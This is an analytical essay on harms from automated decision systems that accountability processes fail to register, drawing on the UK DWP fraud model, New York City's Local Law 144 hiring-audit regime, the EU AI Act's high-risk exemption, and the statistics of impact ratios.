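# Harms from deployed AI systems that accountability processes miss, and why they go unnoticed

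## What counts as a harm, and what it takes for a review to register one

Governments, employers, hospitals and lenders use automated systems to help decide who gets a benefit payment, a job interview, extra medical care or a loan. Some of these systems are artificial intelligence (AI) models that have learned patterns from past cases, and others apply rules that people wrote by hand. Both kinds can hurt people. Institutions try to catch the harm through accountability processes, which require those who build or use a system to explain its effects to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. These processes include impact assessments, tests, audits, human checks, monitoring, incident reports and complaints, but they still miss some harms. Identifying those harms and explaining why they are missed requires a definition of harm and a test for whether a review has caught it.

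### Harm and wrong

Most articles on algorithmic harm don't define "harm", as Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark point out in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (2024). Those that do usually draw on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defines a harm as a setback to an interest. An interest is anything a person has a stake in, such as health, income or freedom from interference.

Feinberg measures a setback counterfactually, against how the person would have fared had the act not taken place. In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, Perry (2003) discusses this test alongside a historical one, which compares the person's condition after the act with their condition before it. The two tests can give different results. In one of Feinberg's examples, a kidnapper keeps a contestant from a beauty pageant in which she would have won a million dollars. She is no poorer than she was the day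 before, but much poorer than she would have been. Most refusals by automated systems resemble this example. The counterfactual test fits them better because a person whom a hiring tool screens out had no job before and has none after.

The counterfactual test has problems too, and Perry prefers the historical test. Suppose two separately lit fires merge and burn down a house, and either would have been enough. Without the first fire the house would have burned anyway, so on the counterfactual test the person who lit it did no harm. An agency could defend a faulty model in the same way, by arguing that a human caseworker would also have turned the applicant down. That may be true, but the agency would need evidence about what caseworkers did, and if it employs the caseworkers as well as using the model, it is responsible for both.

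Another of Feinberg's cases concerns a negligent doctor who improves a patient's condition, but less than she should have. Calling this a harm requires comparing the result with what the doctor ought to have done. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) identifies five serious objections in the literature and defends the account against them. The account works well enough for reviewing automated systems, provided the reviewer states the baseline, because the same decision can be an improvement on the old manual process and a setback compared with the system working properly.

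A wrong is unjust treatment, an act or omission that nobody could morally defend. Diberardino and colleagues use two cases to distinguish it from a harm. A cancer-screening algorithm that gives a false result can harm a patient even though everyone followed the evidence and best practice. A hiring algorithm can wrong a qualified applicant by rejecting them for belonging to a protected group, even if they disliked the company, happily took a job elsewhere, and so lost nothing they wanted.

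Feinberg uses "harm" in more than one sense. He writes that an earthquake can do enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but that harm in the usual legal sense requires a person to invade the interest. The analysis that Perry quotes also requires fault and a violated right. The ordinary sense is more useful for asking what reviews miss, because a reviewer who looks only for wrongs will overlook setbacks for which nobody is to blame. A bias audit, for example, tests whether a system's results differ between groups such as sexes or ethnic groups, so a tool that makes the same damaging mistakes about every group will pass.

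An AI system can cause harm without malfunctioning. *Assembling Accountability*, from the New York research institute Data & Society, uses facial recognition as an example. A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, but an accurate system can also deter people from attending a protest. In *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) sorted the harms described in 172 works into five kinds: demeaning representations of people, unfair allocation of resources, worse service for some groups, harm between individuals such as harassment, and damage to society at large. They warn that any such list, including their own, steers attention towards some problems and away from others.

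### Why assessors record impacts instead

Assessors record impacts, which stand in for the harms people suffer. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) drew this distinction in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* from the history of environmental, fiscal, privacy and human-rights assessments. An impact is an effect that the parties to an assessment have chosen to define and measure. In a hiring example from Data & Society, the impact is a difference in error rates between men and women, and the harm is a person's unfair exclusion from the job. An assessor can calculate the error rates from a spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet doesn't show how being excluded affected that person's life.

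Institutions make this substitution because harms depend on people's circumstances, while institutions need quantities they can standardise, compare and assign to a responsible party. Environmental assessors, for example, estimate how much more polluted a river will be with a project than without it, but they do not measure the illnesses or spoiled crops. Metcalf and colleagues argue that assessors of algorithms will most readily detect the impacts for which good metrics already exist, and in the United States those mostly concern the groups that employment discrimination law protects.

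A review can miss a very large harm even when it records others. In 2018 Facebook worked with the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, where critics accused the platform of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants went through the internationally recognised rights and recorded an "actual impact" on security, privacy and freedom of expression, among others. One entry noted that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incite violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the assessment did not mention the refugee crisis itself. Facebook did remove accounts linked to the Myanmar military, partly in response to the assessment.

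Metcalf and colleagues doubt that assessors could ever be sure a more thorough assessment had closed the gap. Assessors judge an assessment by whether it finds the possible harms, but they know about those harms from the assessment itself. Metcalf and colleagues call this circular reasoning the assessor's regress. To get out of it, they want people with different expertise, including those the system affects, to agree that the list of harms is good enough, in front of a body with the authority to demand changes. They would keep measuring impacts, since nobody could act without some agreed measure, but they want the measures to be as close as possible to what people suffer.

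### What makes a process one of accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives the standard definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body with authority. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament or an audit office, but also a superior or a journalist. Consequences range from fines and vetoes to bad publicity. For Bovens they need only be possible, but without that possibility the actor is merely handing out information. Publishing a document is therefore not enough for accountability, because a forum still has to use it.

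Several familiar procedures fall short of this. A company that commissions its own human-rights assessment, then decides which findings to act on, is both actor and forum. Metcalf and colleagues warn that such a company may, over time, set its own standard of compliance. Data & Society accepts that voluntary audits and transparency pledges have important effects but denies that they amount to accountability.

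### The processes in the order a system meets them

Often one organisation, the provider, supplies a system and another, the deployer, uses it on or for people. Between them they may put the system through the following steps, though few systems go through all of them.

| Process | What goes in | What comes out | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist or impact assessment | Officials' or developers' answers about purpose, data and likely effects | A risk level or a report | Mostly managers; sometimes a regulator or the public |
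| Testing before release | Test data or simulated users | Error rates and scores | Developers and whoever approves the release |
| Audit | Past results, or access to the system | A finding on the chosen measures | The client; the public if the auditor publishes |
| Human oversight | A single case, often with the system's output | A decision to approve, change or refuse | Usually nobody outside the case file |
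| Monitoring and incident reports | Logs and outcomes; accounts of events in which the system led to harm | Statistics; incident records | The operating team; a regulator where a duty to report exists |
| Complaint and appeal | The affected person's account | A decision upheld or changed | A complaints handler, ombudsman or court |

Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire for the first step. In the version Metcalf and colleagues examined, officials answer questions such as whether the stakes are very high and whether the effects are reversible, and their scores place the system in a risk tier. Canadian critics found this shallow because nobody had to explain how the system works. *AI Harmonics* (2025) argues more broadly that predefined checklists and internal audits miss new and unforeseen harms.

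Tests give more precise numbers, but they measure things less directly connected to people's lives. When generative AI adapts to each user, harm can arise over regular use. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that one-off tests with simulated users may miss this harm entirely. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a study of how existing AI measures relate to system parts and harms, found a significant gap between where evaluators measure and where harm occurs.

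Auditors can get closer because they can examine a system already in use. Some laws, such as New York City's law on hiring tools, require audits, but outsiders also do them uninvited. The Gender Shades project, led by Joy Buolamwini, showed that commercial facial analysis systems performed worst on darker-skinned women. A follow-up found that the systems the project had audited were significantly less biased than systems it had not. So outside audits can work, but outside auditors cannot see the design documents or order a change, as Metcalf and colleagues note. Internal auditors can see the documents, but they answer to the company.

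*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) holds that the most informative measure of a system in use is what happened to the people it scored, flagged or advised. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has some data of this kind, so the paper is too sweeping when it says that such data "does not even exist". The DWP uses a machine-learning model to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, for risk of fraud. High-risk requests go to an employee, who decides whether to pay without being told the rating or that the model sent the case. Analysts later compare the results across groups.

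DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) gives that comparison for the year to March 2025. The model was 2.27 times as likely to refer non-UK nationals as UK nationals, but their referrals were correct about as often, with a ratio of 0.97 that was not statistically different from 1. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, and their referrals were correct only 0.58 times as often. Age was the only legally protected characteristic the analysts could measure, because too few referred claimants had answered the optional equality questions.

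Human oversight and monitoring miss different things here. An employee looking at one request cannot see a pattern across nationalities. The analysts can see the pattern, but they count a referral as correct whenever the employee refuses payment, so they count the wrongful refusal of an honest claimant as a success for the model. A complaint or an appeal might reveal the error, if the claimant knows that something went wrong and pursues it.

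### Three conditions, and four awkward cases

A harm counts as registered when a responsible body has it on record, has tied it to the system, and can act on it. The first condition excludes harms known only privately. The second matters because a record that doesn't identify the cause gives nobody a reason to change the system. The third, which comes from Bovens, matters because a record that can't lead to consequences is only information.

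Suppose a woman complains that an online system stopped her payments, and the handler closes the complaint as user error because she ticked the wrong box. An organisation that could act has the complaint on file, but it is recorded as her mistake, so a later search for faults in the system would not find it. The harm is unregistered, and she is arguably worse off than with no record, because the record counts against her.

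Or suppose that engineers know the same system misreads certain dates, but they log the bug and tell nobody outside the team. The fault clearly lies in the system, and a lawyer might well say that the company knew. But the people who could suspend the system or compensate those affected have nothing to judge, and the log doesn't identify anyone the bug hurt. If the engineers fix it without reporting it, they prevent future harm, but the past harm remains unregistered.

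A harm that appears only in the press is the hardest of the four to classify, because Bovens accepts a journalist as a forum and publicity as a consequence. The nearest documented case is from San José, California, which was testing cameras and image-recognition software on a city vehicle to detect potholes, illegal dumping, tents and vehicles in which people live. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe how residents in a community assessment worried that the city would use the software to punish homeless people. While that assessment was under way, *The Guardian* ran a front-page article that raised many of the same concerns, and the city then dropped tents and lived-in vehicles from its goals and turned to road safety. Young and Kneese, whose own organisation was running the assessment, say that the article did more than the assessment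 to galvanise the city. The parallel is imperfect, because people in San José feared the harm but had not yet suffered it. Still, the case suggests that a press report registers a harm only once someone with power over the system has to answer it, however many people have read it.

Finally, an organisation may see a harm and accept it. The DWP recorded the disparities, attributed them to its model and had the power to act. It judged it "reasonable and proportionate" to keep the model running, and said it would retrain it. Its reasons were that a person makes every decision, that the median delay was one day for requests the model flagged and an employee then approved, and that the model finds fraud about three times as well as random selection. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, from the campaign group Big Brother Watch, calls the model "riddled with algorithmic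 bias". Even if the group is right, the department has still registered the disparity. But its acceptance does not cover the wrongful refusals that the statistics count as successes.

This record needed outsiders to bring it under public scrutiny. A freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, made public an internal analysis from February 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded the department had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning, and that the department then committed to publishing its analysis.

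A second forum, the UK watchdog for EU citizens' rights (IMA), was satisfied and closed its inquiry in August 2026 without further action. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) cites classified information showing that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This settles whether the model uses nationality as an input, but the 2.27 figure measures its output, and a model can produce such a gap from other details that correlate with nationality. The IMA discussed the published figures with the department, but outsiders cannot check the assurances it received.

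An unnoticed harm is one that nobody has connected with the system, perhaps not even the person who suffers it. An unregistered harm may be common knowledge among claimants, engineers or reporters, but it fails at least one of the three conditions. An unremedied harm is one that nobody has put right, though it may be registered. Every unnoticed harm is also unregistered, so "missed" can mean unregistered.

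### Is "missed" only hindsight?

Reviewers might object that this is unfair to them. A harm that looks obvious after a scandal was one possibility among hundreds beforehand, and they may well have considered it and judged it small next to the benefits. This objection has considerable merit. Metcalf and colleagues themselves say that no assessment can foresee every harm, and that organisations can only answer for impacts that their assessments could foresee.

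But "missed" describes the state of the record, and reviewers can miss a harm through no fault of their own. A harm that somebody weighed and accepted leaves traces: a description of it, a date, the people who bear it, the reasons for going ahead, and ideally someone who could have overruled the decision. The DWP's document contains most of this. Without these traces, nobody can tell whether an organisation weighed the harm or never thought of it, and every organisation has a motive to claim afterwards that it weighed it.

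If organisations answer only for harms their assessors foresaw, they also have an incentive to employ assessors who foresee little. Failing to foresee a harm is a weaker excuse once a system is in use, because the people who run monitoring and handle complaints don't have to predict harms. Their job is to find the ones that have already happened.

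## Systems that never come under review

Nobody can record a harm from a system that no reviewer examines. Many laws leave it to the organisation that sells or uses a system to decide whether the law covers it, a practice known as self-classification. Regulators in other fields also rely on self-classification, and it often does little damage there because an inspector can see a factory chimney and ask for the permit. A hiring model isn't visible from outside in this way, and an employer who decides that the law doesn't apply may file nothing, which leaves applicants and regulators with no decision to dispute.

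### How an employer decides whether the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented case. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023. It forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The law was the first to require such audits of commercial systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024).

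A tool falls under the law only if it "substantially assists or replaces" a person's discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, spelled out what this means in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Meeting any one of three tests is enough:

- The employer relies solely on the tool's score, tag, classification or ranking and considers nothing else.
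- The employer uses that output as one criterion among several and gives it more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that rests on other factors, including a person's judgement.

All of these describe how the employer uses the model, so two employers with identical models can differ in legal status, as Wright and colleagues point out. Suppose a bank and a hospital rank applicants with the same résumé-scoring model. The bank gives the model's score 60% of the total and the recruiter's rating 40%, so it needs an audit. The hospital reverses the weights and doesn't need one. But the hospital's recruiters rate almost everyone 6 or 7 out of 10, while the model's scores run from 1 to 10. For those applicants, the recruiter's rating can change the total by at most 0.6 points, while the model's score can change it by up to 3.6. The model therefore determines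 most of the hospital's ranking, even though the hospital doesn't need an audit. A lawyer might argue that "weight" should mean a score's actual effect on the ranking, but someone outside the hospital would first have to learn these numbers.

The law still covers a tool when a person makes the final choice. In its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department explains that the law applies to screening at any stage, so an employer that discards the bottom half of applicants on score alone needs an audit even if a manager interviews everyone who remains. Many people seem to believe otherwise. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service, for *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), that companies can escape the law by claiming some human involvement. That misreads the rule, though companies may well avoid audits this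 way in practice.

The same guidance excludes tools that search résumé banks or invite people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. The law therefore does not protect people whom such a tool never invites. The vendor usually knows the most about the model but has no duty to have it audited.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. In the last round of public comments, civil society groups often asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" condition, arguing that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep the condition, and the department kept it. However, the department also widened its technical definition of machine learning between its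 second draft and the final rule.

### What a missing audit means

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators at Cornell University search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample leaned towards firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for warehouse or restaurant work. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

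The researchers decline to conclude that the other 373 employers broke the law. Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation, because the employer decides whether the law applies. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation. The term describes what the public can know, and an employer may still know whether it is complying. They list seven possible explanations for finding no audit, which have quite different legal consequences under the city's rules.

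| Why an outsider finds nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses a tool and has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Only if that decision is wrong |
| It sends candidates the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice goes; the audit summary must still be online |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, since the summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |
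| It uses a tool and has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit and keeps the results back to limit its legal risk | Yes |

Of the 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some are probably right, but they didn't have to show their reasoning, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge it. One company said it uses such tools elsewhere but has stopped using them for jobs in New York.

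The number of published audits is uncertain because New York City keeps no central register. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black reported finding results from five companies in the law's first months. Wright and colleagues, searching at about the same time, found audits from 14 employers. By September 2024 a volunteer tracker listed about 25, according to Columbia News Service. These counts can't be converted into a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of New York's many thousands of employers use a tool that the law covers.

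### Enforcement that began with those who had come forward

A regulator could resolve null compliance by demanding to see the tools. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a report on New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025, and judged it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. The department declined to investigate them all fully, so the number of actual violations is unknown.

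The way the department chose those companies matters more than the gap between one and 17. Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies whose paperwork the city checked came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled the lists. An employer that had wrongly decided it was exempt therefore could not have been in the sample.

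That left complaints as the main way to reach everyone else, and hardly anyone complained. The department had received no complaints by September 2024. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, put the total for the audit period at "very few", and RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a page from a company that sells compliance templates, puts it at two. People who tried to complain may not have got through. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer instead. Complainants are also supposed to give the tool's name and type, which an applicant is unlikely to know if the employer has posted no notice.

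The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond following up complaints. The first point is weak because calls were misrouted and the department did not search for undeclared tools, so it would have seen little evidence of violations even if they were common. The point about resources is more serious. The department's powers are also disputed. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving it no power to investigate proactively, while the state auditors concluded that it could act without a complaint but rarely did.

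Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer filing instructions, better tracking of complaints and closer checks of published audits. It refused the measures that would have reached undeclared systems, which were researching why complaints were so rare and setting up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about.

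The city has since changed course, at least in tone. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in early 2026 with more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools, though law firms have a commercial interest in warning clients. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes his strategy as enforcing existing laws. The department's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* now states that people can report an employer for skipping an audit, and New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. These steps could help, but real change would require the department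 to start looking for tools that nobody has declared.

### The European Union's exemption and its long transition

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing decisions. The system must also do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents; improve work a person has already finished; detect departures from earlier decision patterns, such as a teacher's usual grading, without replacing the human assessment; or do preparatory work for an assessment.

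The provider makes this judgement itself, as the New York employer does, but the European version has better safeguards. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work, so most tools that score job applicants should count as high-risk however little weight an employer gives the score. The 2024 text also requires a provider that claims the exemption to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

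Registration reduces the null compliance seen in New York, because claiming an exemption leaves a record. But this works only for providers that accept that their system is on the Annex III list. A provider that decides its product is not a hiring tool, or not AI, does not register it.

None of this has been properly tested. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. These duties include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, and some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. A system already on the market by the new date has to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

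If a vendor releases a hiring model in November 2027 and leaves it substantially unchanged, private employers could use it indefinitely without triggering the AI Act's high-risk duties. The same model released two months later would have to meet them all. Exempting older products is reasonable because firms built them under different rules, and Orrick notes that problems with the technical standards helped cause the delay. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to release early and to describe later changes as minor. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to these older systems, but neither requires the AI Act's reviews.

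### Software too simple to count as AI

People can lose a job or a benefit because of a formula written into a program 20 years ago, but legal definitions of AI tend to exclude such software. The EU's AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. New York's rule covers a technique only if a computer at least partly identifies the inputs and how important each one is, in order to improve accuracy. The rule therefore does not cover a model whose weights people set by hand, and Groves and colleagues observe that this is true even if those people chose the weights in order to discriminate.

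An early federal case shows how odd the result can be. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle claims of age discrimination. Wright and colleagues describe its software as automatically screening out all older applicants. A fixed age limit involves no learning, so a program that applied one would probably not need an audit under Local Law 144, whereas a model that had learned a slight preference for younger people might. (The audit would not have tested for age anyway.)

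Lawmakers have a reason to require audits of learned models but not of hand-written rules. Anyone who reads a hand-written rule can see what it does, while a learned model may surprise even its developers, and ordinary discrimination law covers both. But rejected applicants don't have access to the rules, and vendors can avoid audits by fixing the weights by hand.

### Why declared systems may be the cleaner ones

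These cases support an argument that the worst systems are among the least likely to be reviewed. Reviews under such laws examine only the systems that operators declare, and operators largely control whether to declare them. Declaring a system has disadvantages for its operator, especially when the results are bad. If all of that is true, the systems that come under review will look better than the ones that don't.

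The New York record strongly supports the claim that reviews reach only declared systems, at least for bias audits and the city's own checks. But elsewhere, a freedom of information request brought out the DWP's internal fairness analysis, and a discrimination lawsuit can expose a tool that no one declared. Both routes depend on somebody already suspecting that a system exists.

Operators have considerable but not complete control over whether their systems are declared. The law defines which tools are covered, and an employer that misapplies the definition is breaking the law. In practice, the department leaves the initial judgement to employers. Its presentation for auditors, *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry*, advises employers to consult experts about whether their tools qualify. Cunningham and Witt report that when the department had to decide such questions itself,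 it did not consistently use the technical help available from another city office.

Declaring a tool does burden employers, though they sometimes exaggerate how much. In a comment on the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* rule page, the hospital group NYU Langone Health objected that giving notice ten business days before using a tool would delay urgent hiring. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a single year. But the final rule allows a general notice on the employer's website, and the department's guidance confirms that once ten days have passed the employer can use the tool for any later vacancy, so the delay happens only once.

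Legal exposure is a bigger deterrent. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their audit results but sets no pass mark, so an employer with a poor result can keep using the tool but must publish potential evidence for anyone who wants to sue. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum penalty of $547,500 a year for not publishing, and note that a federal or private discrimination case can cost much more. A lawyer might well therefore advise against publishing. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. This testimony is second-hand, but it is the best evidence that some employers deliberately withhold audits.

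Some organisations declare when they don't have to. Five software vendors published audits early on although the law didn't require them to, and one employer posted an audit under a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. Declaring must therefore have benefits too, such as reputation or a sales advantage. The published audits are still probably a skewed sample, because organisations have more reason to publish good results than bad ones. This doesn't establish how many undeclared tools hurt anyone.

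### Would a wider scope be worse?

Employers and vendors can fairly reply that a narrow scope spares harmless tools. Software that transcribes interviews, which New York's rule expressly excludes, doesn't need an annual bias audit. If the law required one for every spreadsheet, auditors would spend their time on trivia and many firms would ignore it. Overreach can also change behaviour in unwelcome ways. A lawyer told Columbia News Service that some clients had stopped using AI screening to avoid the audits. The lawyer worried that they would go back to recruiting through alumni networks, which bias audits don't cover either.

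I would not dispute any of that as a case for having limits.

The problem with New York's law is that it requires an audit for the bank in the earlier example but not for the hospital, although both expose applicants to the same model. Wright and colleagues would base the law's coverage on a tool's purpose, so that it included any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer claims to do with the result. Connecticut has moved partly in this direction. From October 2027, according to Cunningham and Witt, its law will cover any computational process that handles personal data and produces a substantial factor in an employment decision, which seems to include hand-written rules. The law requires much less of employers, who must notify people but need no bias audit. Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by requiring a short public entry for every scoring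 tool and a full audit for those that matter most.

### Public inventories as a substitute

Such entries would amount to an inventory, and defenders of narrow audit laws sometimes argue that inventories can fill the gap. New York City has one for its own agencies, which report each year under Local Law 35 on the algorithmic tools they use. The list doesn't cover private employers, so it can't show which of them wrongly exempted themselves from Local Law 144. But it can be used to test whether inventories avoid the problem of self-classification.

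For New York City's inventory of algorithmic tools, agencies identify their own tools and report those that come from sophisticated data analysis, play a part in agency decisions and have a material effect on the public. At a 2024 council hearing, summarised in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on discrepancies between state comptroller's audit and agency reports* (2024), a council member asked why the inventory omitted tools that state auditors had found at the education department. The city's technology office replied that agencies were responsible for identifying and reporting their tools, with guidance from the office. Some of the missing tools may not have met the criteria, but a reader of the inventory could not have known that they existed.

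The Comptroller first criticised the city's "ad hoc" governance of AI in 2023, and his office later checked its progress. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out his recommendations. It had set up a steering committee and begun assessing the risks of AI tools, and its March 2026 inventory listed a record number of tools. But the inventory was still incomplete and relied on self-reporting by agencies, risk assessments were voluntary or consultative, and the public had no formal process for raising concerns.

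A longer list is an improvement because outsiders can ask questions about every tool on it, but it doesn't show which tools agencies have left off. To find those tools, the city needs someone with access to the agencies and a reason to look, as the state auditors had when they found the education department's tools. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and take complaints from the public. The law required the city to create it by June 2026. In August, City Hall told reporters that the budget included six positions for it.

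## Harms hidden by what the review measures

Even an auditor who has access to a system, follows every rule and gets the arithmetic right can miss a harm by leaving out some applicants, combining data from several employers or measuring the wrong outcome. New York City's hiring audits illustrate this well because Local Law 144 prescribes the calculation and some employers publish the results.

### What the impact ratio compares

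A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom a tool puts through to the next stage. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. For tools that score people instead of selecting them, New York's auditors use the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample in place of the selection rate.

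Federal agencies in the United States use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which they generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8, right at the threshold. The rule isn't the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 doesn't require tools to meet it.

An auditor can calculate the impact ratio without knowing who would have been good at the job, which makes it practical for a tool in daily use. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) points out that, for the same reason, equal ratios don't show that the tool judged anyone correctly. Suppose a tool picks the 40 best-qualified of 100 men, but picks 40 of 100 women at random. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, but on average 24 of the 40 best-qualified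 women lose their place to less qualified women.

### Applicants whose group nobody knows

The fullest study of the New York audits is *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025). They collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Of these audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

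The audits do record some disparities, although this seems to contradict *Null Compliance*, which found that 96% of the 386 ratios in an earlier batch of 13 reports were above 0.8. Each report contained about 30 ratios, so the remaining 4% averages roughly one low ratio per report.

They also leave many people out. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several there were far more unknown applicants than known ones. The law tells auditors to state how many people this affects and to calculate the ratios from everyone else. To find out how much difference the missing people could make, Gerchick and colleagues worked out the highest and lowest selection rates a group could have had. Suppose the tool assessed $a_{app}$ people known to belong to group $a$ and selected $a_{sel}$ of them, and that $x$ more applicants are of unknown group. The group's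 true selection rate, $SR_a$, then lies within these bounds:

$$\frac{a_{sel}}{a_{app}+x} \;\le\; SR_a \;\le\; \frac{a_{sel}+x}{a_{app}+x}$$

Suppose all the applicants whose group is unknown belong to group $a$. The group's selection rate is then lowest if the tool rejected them all and highest if it selected them all. Dividing these two bounds by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

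Suppose the tool selected 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, the most selected group's rate is 0.5, and another 50 applicants did not state their group. The auditor publishes a ratio of 0.45/0.5, or 0.9, which looks acceptable. But if all 50 belonged to the first group, its true rate could be as low as 45/150, or 0.3, if the tool selected none of them, and as high as 95/150, or about 0.63, if it selected them all. The ratio could therefore be from 0.6 to about 1.27.

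Across the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound under 0.8.

These bounds are extreme, and Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely all to come from one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell from 70% to 28%. In the example, if the group makes up half of the known applicants, it would get 25 of the 50 unknown ones, and the range would narrow to between 0.72 and 1.12. This milder assumption may not be realistic either, since it requires every group to be equally willing to answer questions about race and sex. The researchers' reading of earlier work suggested that this was unlikely.

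Each percentage is the share of ratios that could be below 0.8, given the published figures, including any that were already below it. The percentages don't estimate how many hiring tools are biased. Some of the uncertainty is avoidable, because the employer knows how many applicants of unknown group the tool selected. If it selected 20 of the 50 in the example, the ratio must lie between about 0.69 and 1.08, whatever groups those applicants belong to, as long as the top group's rate stays the same. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate the selection rate for these applicants, which the law doesn't require.

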